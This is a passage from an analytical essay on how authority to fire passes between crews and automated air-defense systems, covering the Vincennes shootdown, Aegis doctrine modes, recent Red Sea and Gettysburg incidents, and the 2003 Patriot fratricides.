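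These errors also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. It was actually climbing at a lower speed inside the corridor.

### How long the captain had

How long Captain Will Rogers had to decide depends on when one starts counting. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Fogarty calculated that Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers had less than a minute to make the actual decision, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. Until then, Rogers had been mostly occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns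 had jammed, and to keep the other pointed at the boats, the crew turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

Rogers had little time mainly because his ship was close to an airfield and he was in the middle of another fight, not because the airliner was fast. At 380 knots, or about 195 meters per second, it was more than a third slower than an Exocet. Crowe said that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew more time to decide, but that much of this advantage disappears near a land base.

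Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but he held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He did not think he could wait much longer, because his defensive missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and some of them correctly identified it as a civilian flight. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because of its path and the lack of radar signals from it. It was easier for them to stay calm because the aircraft wasn't flying toward their ship. On the Vincennes, an officer noticed the aircraft slowly climbing and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit the airliner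 38 seconds later.

### Did the Stark lead to the shootdown?

The attack on the Stark changed the instructions Rogers worked under, and he may have been overcorrecting for Brindel. Fogarty names "the Stark incident" among 16 considerations on which Rogers primarily based his decision, and also mentions the thought of it as one of the human factors that affected people that day.

But the report contains another list, with references to Rogers's testimony, of 16 indicators he recalled using. It includes the reported descent, the military code, the lack of response to warnings, and intelligence about a possible attack over the July 4 weekend, but not the Stark. The Stark's influence on this decision may therefore be Fogarty's inference. The inference is reasonable, since any captain in the Gulf in 1988 would have known what had happened to the Stark, but it doesn't show that Rogers would otherwise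 have held fire.

More recent events also pointed toward firing. In April 1988 the crew of USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that had ignored warnings and kept approaching. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas about a week before the shootdown. But Rogers let the aircraft come well inside 20 miles, which suggests that avoiding Brindel's fate was not his overriding concern.

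The Stark attack may also have affected how the Vincennes crew interpreted silence. The notice issued after the attack warned pilots that failing to answer could put them in danger, and the airliner's failure to answer counted heavily against it. Yet silence was poor evidence of hostile intent. The crew sent five of its nine warnings on a military frequency. Ships arriving in the Gulf had been told that on this frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft." The crew sent the other four on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening because they were busy with takeoff and talking to air traffic controllers. American crews had challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shootdown, and only two were airliners, so they had little practice in recognizing how a confused or inattentive airline crew would behave.

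### Whether automation would have held fire

The Vincennes case seems to support more automation. The system had the correct altitude, speed and code, but the crew mistook the aircraft for a diving fighter. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied solely on the information from the ship's system, he might not have fired. The tapes also show that the crew was coping badly. One operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before an officer completed the steps needed for it to work.

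But Fogarty's remark is about better information for a human decision, and it doesn't show that a machine with authority to fire would not have fired. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe stressed, so an automatic setting would have had to rely on criteria written beforehand. The orders then in force labeled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy," an instruction Crist said he would correct. A system set to fire at any such aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer could have fired at 20 miles, without the extra time Rogers allowed.

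Better criteria could have spared aircraft that were climbing and using a civilian code. But Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed commercial routes, so an attacker could have exploited this exception. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained a possible enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He also thought it unlikely that the false report of a descent had determined Rogers's decision, but Crist thought it "may have been pivotal." If Crist was right, showing Rogers the correct altitude might have saved the airliner.

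The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended exploring a way for them to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. He also wanted vital information separated from the rest so that commanders would not have to keep switching between displays. These changes would help commanders use the system's accurate data while leaving the decision to fire with them.

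The two cases also show a problem with how harm is counted in the second premise. American sailors died and the captain lost his career after the Stark's crew waited, whereas the people killed when Rogers fired were airline passengers. The Pentagon cleared Rogers and the crew but faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the Secretary of Defense directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn. A navy can therefore have strong reasons to fire sooner even when firing sooner kills more people, because most of the harm from a mistaken shot falls on someone else.

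## The Aegis system and its Auto-Special mode

The third premise is that authority passes to the machine because keeping it with people is a disadvantage. Aegis is a good test because a ship's captain chooses how much authority to hand over and can take it back within seconds. The system connects a warship's radar to the weapons it uses against aircraft, ships and submarines. The US Navy first fielded it in 1983, and more than 80 American warships had it when Scharre described how crews use it in *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, based his description on what he learned from Captain Pete Galluch, who then commanded the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia.

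### Rules that a captain approves in advance

A computer called Command and Decision controls the radar and weapons. It follows "doctrine statements", which are in effect small programs that set its response to a given kind of target. On an Aegis ship, "doctrine" can mean these programs as well as its usual military sense of written guidance for people.

The officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis form a doctrine review board, which starts drafting the statements months before a deployment. The board considers the missions it expects and the weapons the ship might face, so a destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf. The captain approves the statements. At sea, only the captain may activate them, unless the captain has delegated that power in written orders to the tactical action officer on watch. Switching statements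 on takes seconds, one at a time or in groups.

This is predelegation by the captain, who will command the ship in the fight. How much authority the captain delegates depends on which setting a statement uses.

### The four settings

Before a ship can fire a missile, the crew or the system must work out a firing solution, the data the missile needs to reach its target. The settings differ in how they divide this work, and the decision to fire, between the crew and the system.

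| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does before a missile leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the radar track | Selects the target, works out the firing solution and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Completes the remaining steps, decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Carries out more of the steps | Takes a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions | Nothing, but can stop the engagement |

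The names are misleading, because Auto SM sounds automatic but keeps a person in the loop. Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop.

In every setting, the crew also controls the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that works on the hardware rather than through the software. While the key is out or turned to red, no current can reach the weapons, whatever the computer has ordered. Turning it to green lets current through. The "nothing" in the table's last row therefore assumes that someone has already turned the key to green.

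A captain can apply different settings to different threats at the same time. For example, a captain entering a dangerous strait might activate two statements, with conditions invented here for illustration. The first applies Auto SM to any unidentified aircraft that approaches within 20 nautical miles. The second applies Auto-Special to anything that flies toward the ship below 50 meters and faster than 250 meters per second, as a cruise missile would.

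When an unidentified plane crosses the 20-mile line, the computer prepares the shot, but a sailor must fire the interceptor, so the captain can spend another minute on radio warnings. If an Exocet comes over the horizon, 24 kilometers away, and the key is green, the computer launches an interceptor itself, and the crew can only decide whether to stop it.

The captain still decides whether to fire at aircraft, which are easier to misidentify and usually leave more time, but has given up that decision for missiles. This division depends on classifying each object correctly. If a friendly jet is misclassified as a missile, nobody has to approve the shot, so the error also removes the human check that might have caught it.

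### A demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch arranged for qualified sailors to demonstrate the settings to Scharre at their usual consoles, with simulated targets. In manual mode, three sailors called out each completed step, the tactical action officer turned the key to green, Galluch gave the order, and a sailor pressed the button. Identifying the target, deciding and launching took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" between the turn of the key and the launch.

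By the earlier calculations, a supersonic Sunburn missile takes about 22 seconds to fly from the radar horizon to the last useful intercept. If the manual procedure takes 50 seconds, it is far too slow. Semi-Auto, at under 25, might be fast enough, and Auto-Special, at perhaps five, leaves time for a second shot. An Exocet takes 74 seconds to cover the same distance, so even the manual procedure would allow one shot. However, the sailors were demonstrating the procedure and knew that a hostile target was coming. A crew in doubt about a real contact would need longer.

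Scharre was surprised by how little the crew relied on the automation. With Auto-Special active, they kept the key at red until the target was on the screen and Galluch ordered it turned. The tactical action officer turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the sailors let the computer fire and then pressed a button that destroyed the missile in flight. Scharre concluded that they used the automation but still made the decision themselves.

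That is a fair description of what he saw, but it may not apply to a real saturation attack. In the demonstration, the officer turned the key only after the target appeared, so a person approved that particular shot even in Auto-Special. Against many missiles at once, a crew that turned the key for each one would lose much of the speed the captain had chosen the mode for. If the crew instead left the key at green, they could still turn it back, but this would block every further launch, including those against real missiles.

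The in-flight abort is more selective, since it can stop one mistaken shot and leave the other interceptors alone. It helps only if somebody notices the mistake before impact, which on the Vincennes would have meant within 38 seconds.

### Why ships sail with no doctrine active

Galluch told Scharre that a captain does not leave weapons doctrine active unless he expects a fight. He was comfortable sailing for months with none active, as long as the doctrine statements were tested and ready. Because an active statement might match something harmless, a crew arriving in a new region runs the statements with the weapons disabled to see whether ordinary traffic would have triggered a shot. A crew loses little by keeping the statements off, because it can fire manually in under a minute and activate a statement in seconds.

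Crews sort their doctrine statements into two groups. Non-saturation doctrine is for when they can weigh each contact carefully. Saturation doctrine, which includes Auto-Special, is for saturation attacks. Galluch would group the saturation statements behind a single button, after testing how they overlap.

In his view, manual control works well against one or two missiles, but a watch team of ten or twelve misses things when it is directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles arrive from several directions. He favors delegation more because of the number of demands on the crew than because of the speed of any one missile.

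This supports a narrower version of the third premise. The crew gives the machine authority when they are about to be overwhelmed, and the captain takes it back by switching the doctrine off. The rest of the time, the Navy accepts a slower first shot to reduce the chance of an accidental one. The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to recognize the start of an attack in time to press the button, and the crew of the Stark did not. The evidence is also limited, because Galluch was showing a visitor how crews are supposed to work, and a captain in a long campaign might leave far more switched on.

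### A decision lost or a decision made earlier

Galluch described the goal, even in Auto-Special, as making sure "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". Defenders of predelegation usually argue that people make this decision when they write the rule. On an Aegis ship, that earlier decision may even be better than one made during an attack, because the review board has months, intelligence reports and test results, while someone at a console may have 20 seconds and several people talking at once over a headset. The people who write the rule also serve at sea under it, and the captain is responsible for what it does.

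The opposing view is that a statement may match objects the captain never had in mind. No board can predict months ahead which friendly jet will return late with a faulty transponder. Scharre, who generally admires how the Navy runs Aegis, gives two further reasons to expect surprises in war. Running a statement with the weapons disabled shows only how it handles peacetime traffic, and an enemy who finds a gap in a fixed rule can keep exploiting it until a person notices and changes the rule.

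Both views are partly right. A captain who activates Auto-Special decides what kinds of object the ship should shoot at, and the computer determines whether a given object is of that kind. Little is lost when the target is as easy to identify as a Sunburn missile. With aircraft, identification is most of the problem, and leaving it to a fixed rule means that no person makes the most important decision, which is whether a particular aircraft is a target.

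Aegis would be a case of erosion if captains began using Auto-Special against targets that are easy to misidentify, or stopped switching it off. Such a change would probably appear during long periods of combat.

### Combat in the Red Sea

On October 19, 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down missiles and drones that Houthi forces had launched from Yemen, in a fight that lasted hours. According to Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, it was the first confirmed interception of this kind by an American warship in the Red Sea. The ship went on to carry out 51 engagements in six months.

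Its captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, put the time "from start to finish" against anti-ship ballistic missiles at nine to 20 seconds. A crew working at the manual pace of the Dahlgren demonstration would probably have been too slow. Robertson said his crew had followed pre-planned responses, which could mean active doctrine statements, well-rehearsed human drills or both. Stancy does not report which Aegis setting the crew used.

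Robertson also said, according to Task & Purpose, that the speed of these missiles meant he had to have "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers. This suggests that he did not expect to make every decision himself. If so, time pressure moved some authority from the captain to another person, a more junior officer. The third premise does not account for this possibility.

Drones are harder to identify than missiles, according to an active-duty officer quoted in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). The officer said that a missile is easy to recognize from its speed and its origin in Yemen, but that drones "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer commander said that when a drone and a friendly jet are on a similar bearing and at a similar range, operators or radar systems can swap the two tracks. Crews therefore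 train to select each new contact, query it and check it again. He called this hard with a couple of aircraft and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

A captain in that situation has the strongest reason to turn to saturation doctrine, but that is also when a rule that sorts objects by type is most likely to misclassify a friendly aircraft. The crews' overall record was good, however. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz that the ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50 and had handled them "by and large" correctly.

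### The Gettysburg shootdown

Early on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

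The Navy released its investigation a year later, with many of the conclusions blacked out. The Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew had no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes investigators as finding that members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. As the jets came back, the watch was changing over, and a helicopter landing had forced the crew to reduce the ship's radar coverage. The watch team also did not know that the system that identifies friendly aircraft was malfunctioning.

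The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. After the first report of an engagement, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer overseeing the battle for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, long after both missiles had been fired.

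Investigators attributed the decision to shoot to the ship's commanding officer and found it wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain a good one. The commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, finished his tour and handed over command in January 2025 (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident*, 2025).

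The ship's Aegis mode is less clear. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's summary, does not give the setting, and neither do the accounts in TWZ, Air Force Times and The Aviationist. Investigators wrote of a decision to engage these particular aircraft, and the crew targeted a third jet but then spared it. Both facts fit a mode in which a person had to fire, but neither rules out Auto-Special, since a captain who had activated it might also be said to have decided to shoot.

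If a person did approve each shot, having a human in the loop did not save the jet. Investigators found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). A month before the shootdown, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) had presented Aegis as a case in which too little trust in the automation caused harm. The Vincennes crew had misread correct data from the system, while the Gettysburg crew trusted a picture that was wrong.

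Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote before the Navy released its findings and does not name his informants. He says that the system automatically queries a target before any shot and will not fire if it receives a valid friendly reply. He believes that undisclosed software faults left such replies stuck in the Command and Decision computer that night. He also says that one operator on the ship had received a friendly reply from the jet earlier, and that someone on the carrier announced over the radio that it was friendly, but not forcefully enough.

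If Eyer is right, the ship had an automatic safeguard against a human mistake, and it failed because of the same computer that would control the firing in Auto-Special. Whether that mode would have fired at the jets depends on how the crew had written its statements. The system would have repeated the crew's error if a statement relied on the label "cruise missile", but might have held fire if the statement used measured speed and height. The returning F/A-18 in the former destroyer commander's example, at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, is too high and too slow to meet the illustrative conditions above.

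The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and officials told TWZ that the identification problem had affected other ships too. It has also started 15 training initiatives. These measures should give captains and crews a more accurate picture, but the officials did not describe any change in who decides to fire.

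## The Patriot system and the 2003 fratricides

An Aegis captain can delegate the decision to fire at missiles while keeping it for aircraft, but Patriot crews have had a cruder choice. Hawley describes the Patriot's automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement once it has begun. By the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army had come to rely on this mode despite its early guidance. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft followed, which led the Air Force to return the decision to fire to a person other than the console operator.

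### What the mode changes

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station. The control station is the only staffed part of the battery during an air battle, according to the Department of the Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987). An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and the operator fires, according to the MIT slides cited earlier, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004). Six batteries normally make up a battalion, whose headquarters has a similar station.

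In both semi-automatic and automatic mode, the software classifies each radar contact as an aircraft or a kind of missile, and the crew can abort an interceptor after launch. The modes differ in whether the operator or the software fires. If the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, an operator in semi-automatic mode can question the label before firing, but one who accepts it will fire just as the software would have in automatic mode.

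### How automatic fire became routine

Before the Army fielded Patriot, some of its officers wanted automatic to be the normal mode. Hawley worked on studies in the late 1970s and early 1980s that supported the opposite view, at least for defense against aircraft. The engagement software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The 1984 guidance against using automatic mode was consistent with these findings.

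The rule may have weakened within a few years. In the 1987 manual's description of the control station, operators choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures. This is compatible with Hawley's account if every unit's procedures specified semi-automatic mode, but even then a battalion could have changed the rule by itself.

From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used its automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thinks the process was too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. Speed was therefore a reason to hand the decision to the machine, as we would expect if speed pressure erodes human control. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot crews shot none down in that war.

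The Army came home very confident in the system, although its performance was in dispute. Bertuccelli quotes Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, who put the rate of successful intercepts at "possibly even 0%". Patriot had also failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes the failure to the system's timing, which became less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long.

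In 1992, while working on another air defense project, Hawley read the research on how people supervise automated systems and concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but did not persuade them. He also wrote a paper, which the Army Research Laboratory published in 2005. A senior warrant officer who had helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This account is Hawley's own, and he admits that specialists in his field can predict what kinds of error will occur much better than how many or when.

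After 1991, the Army shortened training and staffed Patriot with less experienced crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". By 2003, the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic", according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators, says that the crew's role changed "by degrees" as engineers added automation. Hawley names no order that reversed the early guidance.

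Speed explains only part of this. It is a good reason to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but not to trust the software's classifications, which tests had already called into question. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Raytheon, the main contractor, began modernizing Patriot's software in 1985, but soldiers could give feedback only when the work was nearly complete and the basic design was fixed. If Ding is right, earlier feedback might have made the automatic mode more accurate without slowing it, though it would not have settled whether commanders should use that mode.

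### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on March 23, 2003, two British Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board shared information with American investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder.

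The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the Tornado began to descend, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. A symbol on the display indicated that one was heading directly at the battery. The crew sent an identification query, received no answer and fired. The rules of engagement permitted this as self-defense.

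The criteria were broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The identification check also failed. Coalition aircraft could answer queries in encrypted Mode 4 or unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado did not reply. A ground crew had found the Tornado's equipment in order before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any queries during the mission. The board's best explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

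Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery. The board concluded that this had made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's entire identification system, the codes would have made no difference.

The crew was also cut off from most other sources of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the air traffic would likely have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, derives from it the requirement that operators always have another way to identify an aircraft if the main one fails.

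Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board says about a minute, whereas Hawley's 2007 review says less than ten seconds. They may have started counting at different points, such as the first sign of a threat and the last moment for a decision, but neither explains its figure. The difference matters because an operator with a minute could have asked the neighboring battery about the track, which would have been much harder in ten seconds.

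The board also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would have saved the aircraft even if nobody had looked at the evidence again. But the crew could not have known this, and Patriot training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Tornado was descending to land by the published procedures, and its speed did not require a rushed decision. The urgency came from the software, which had classified it as something faster. Short decision windows are a reason to let a machine classify objects, but a machine that mistakes a slow object for a fast one also shortens the time people believe they have to check.

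### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

A day or two after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an Iraqi air defense system and fired an anti-radiation missile at it.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a commentary that does not identify its sources, says that the missile damaged the radar and that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire, leaving the battery on automatic. If so, no human was in the loop to stop a wrong shot while the crew sheltered. The commentary dates the incident to March 24 and Bertuccelli to March 25, but both say that nobody was hurt.

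This case shows that fratricide can happen even when a person makes the decision. A pilot with seconds to react misidentified a friendly radar, much as the Patriot software had misidentified a friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18

According to Hawley, commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by having batteries put their launchers on standby while remaining in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". They apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. Aegis crews similarly kept the firing key at red with Auto-Special active.

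On April 2, a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

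The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own radar seeker in the last part of its flight. In Hawley's reconstruction, it found no ballistic missile at the expected location and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television station's investigation. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* reports that White had taken off from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk for a mission over central Iraq.

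The Defense Science Board, like Hawley's own 2007 review, says that the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. If so, a working identification reply from the aircraft might have corrected the error. But if the track was false and the interceptor found the aircraft by chance, there was nothing at the reported position to reply.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft, since their displays had shown a missile.

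The Patriot director's order caused the launch, but the director had not decided to fire. Commanders had kept automatic mode and added a human step before it, but headquarters and the battery understood that step differently. A human step protects against a wrong shot only if the person taking it knows that it will fire the weapon. On an Aegis ship, the captain, the officer with the key and the console operators are in the same room and can see which mode is active. The Patriot director was in a separate station and either didn't know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

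### Disagreements over the mode and the count

It is uncertain whether the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode. Bertuccelli says both shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in that mode. Hawley writes that commanders used standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic, which suggests automatic was already the normal setting. But the British summary says the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic mode better. FlightGlobal (2004) says the battery was in "autonomous mode", but in the British summary this means it was operating apart from its headquarters.

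The accounts would be compatible if crews could use automatic fire for ballistic missiles while approving shots at other targets themselves. Hawley's phrase for the batteries' setting on April 2, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", suggests that they could. If so, a person was in the loop for the Tornado and fired relying on the software's identification of the target. Human control would then have been nominal, and setting the switch to semi-automatic would not have saved the aircraft.

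Sources also differ on the error rate. Hawley's 2007 review counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two fratricides, for an error rate of 18 percent. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 percent. The third is the F-16 incident, in which the aircraft fired, not the battery, so the lower figure better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. With so few cases, neither figure reliably predicts how the system would perform in another war.

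### Why false alarms were so common

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's defense against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board counted eight intercepts as successes and one as a probable success. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every missile. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than true ones. The table shows this for several error rates, assuming that the software recognizes all nine missiles and has one chance per sortie to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

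| Chance of mistaking an aircraft for a missile, per sortie | Expected false alarms | Share of "missile" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

If the software mistook one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, more than four out of five of its missile warnings would be wrong. The two shootdowns were rare relative to the number of sorties, at one per 20,500, but not relative to the nine correct engagements.

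Some 60 Patriot units were in the field, and several could detect the same aircraft, often more than once. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations, each a chance for error, so even very unlikely failures could be expected.

Patriot labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and warnings of that kind were probably less likely to be correct. All nine Iraqi missiles in the board's count were ballistic, and neither its summary nor the British one mentions an Iraqi attack with an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every anti-radiation missile warning in the war was false.

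A heavier attack would change the result. With 500 missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm, and more than 99 percent of the warnings would be correct. Engineers had designed Safeguard's automatic logic, which Patriot inherited, for roughly this situation. The board likewise thought Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to Iraq.

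Automatic fire at ballistic missiles could still have been justified despite these numbers, because the two kinds of mistake differ greatly in how many people they kill. Bertuccelli notes that failing to launch could result in thousands of deaths, and shooting down a friendly aircraft in fewer than ten. If a missile that gets through kills 1,000 people and a mistaken shot kills ten, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds about 1 percent. Every row of the table is above that threshold. A toll of 1,000 deaths is extreme for a single missile, but in 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads.

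By the same reasoning, a crew should be less ready to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile than at a ballistic missile. An anti-radiation missile targets the radar, which has nobody inside it during operation, so a mistaken shot at an aircraft is likely to kill more people than a missile that gets through. When an American anti-radiation missile hit a Patriot radar that same week, it injured no one. Self-defense still has some value, because losing a radar can leave troops exposed to the next ballistic missile. But the crew's training and rules gave too little weight to the difference between the two threats.

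### The Air Force takes the decision back

After the second shootdown, the Air Force again required a human decision for each engagement, but assigned that decision to its own controllers, who were outside the battery and could see more of the air traffic. This addressed the problem in the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement but knew little about who else was flying.

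The order was never tested against a ballistic missile, but the times Bertuccelli gives for an engagement allow a rough estimate of how long the Air Force would have had to give its approval. Detecting the launch takes 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target takes 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and loading the data takes another 20, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. The Al Samoud flies for three to four minutes, which would leave 80 to 190 seconds for both the approval and the interceptor's flight.

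Approval might therefore have been possible in the better cases, if the controllers were waiting for the call and the radio link worked. The battery that shot down the Tornado could not reach its own headquarters directly. Commanders also wanted to intercept missiles at high altitude because they might carry chemical warheads, and doing so would have left even less time for approval. Hawley's view that approval would often take too long is plausible, and the delay would have endangered soldiers on the ground.

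The order was possible partly because the mistakes in 2003 had killed a Navy pilot and two British airmen, and the Air Force's own pilots were flying over the same batteries. The Air Force already controlled when Patriot could fire, so it did not need to persuade the Army or wait for a law. The Navy had little institutional reason to make its captains slower to fire after the Vincennes crew killed foreign civilians. The decision was also easier because the missile threat was small, and an Air Force general facing hundreds of incoming missiles might have chosen differently.

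Similar restrictions lasted until at least 2017, so the 2003 order was more than a brief reaction to an embarrassment. But it did not fully restore human control. The Air Force changed who could authorize a shot, while the software still classified objects and automatic mode remained available. The controller's judgment may still depend heavily on a label produced by the battery's computer.

### What the Army changed

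The Defense Science Board recommended moving Patriot toward a "man-in-the-loop" approach, with more operator control over engagements. The Army added oversight to the decision to fire and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It also tested a larger command post, modeled on an Aegis ship's combat information center, that would take over the decision from the battery's small crew. According to Hawley's 2007 review, this reflects an admission that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement alone.

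According to Hawley, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during a 2006 test of the new software and command post. He partly blames poor preparation of the soldiers, which makes it hard to judge the equipment. But in 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley thinks automatic mode is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and warns that a crew that distrusts the machine and intervenes too often could be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and hostile aircraft arriving together, and saw this as a reason for more human control. Both concerns could apply to the same battle. A crew would need automatic fire for the missiles and careful human judgment for the aircraft, just when the software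 was most likely to mistake one for the other.

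## People at the console who do not really decide

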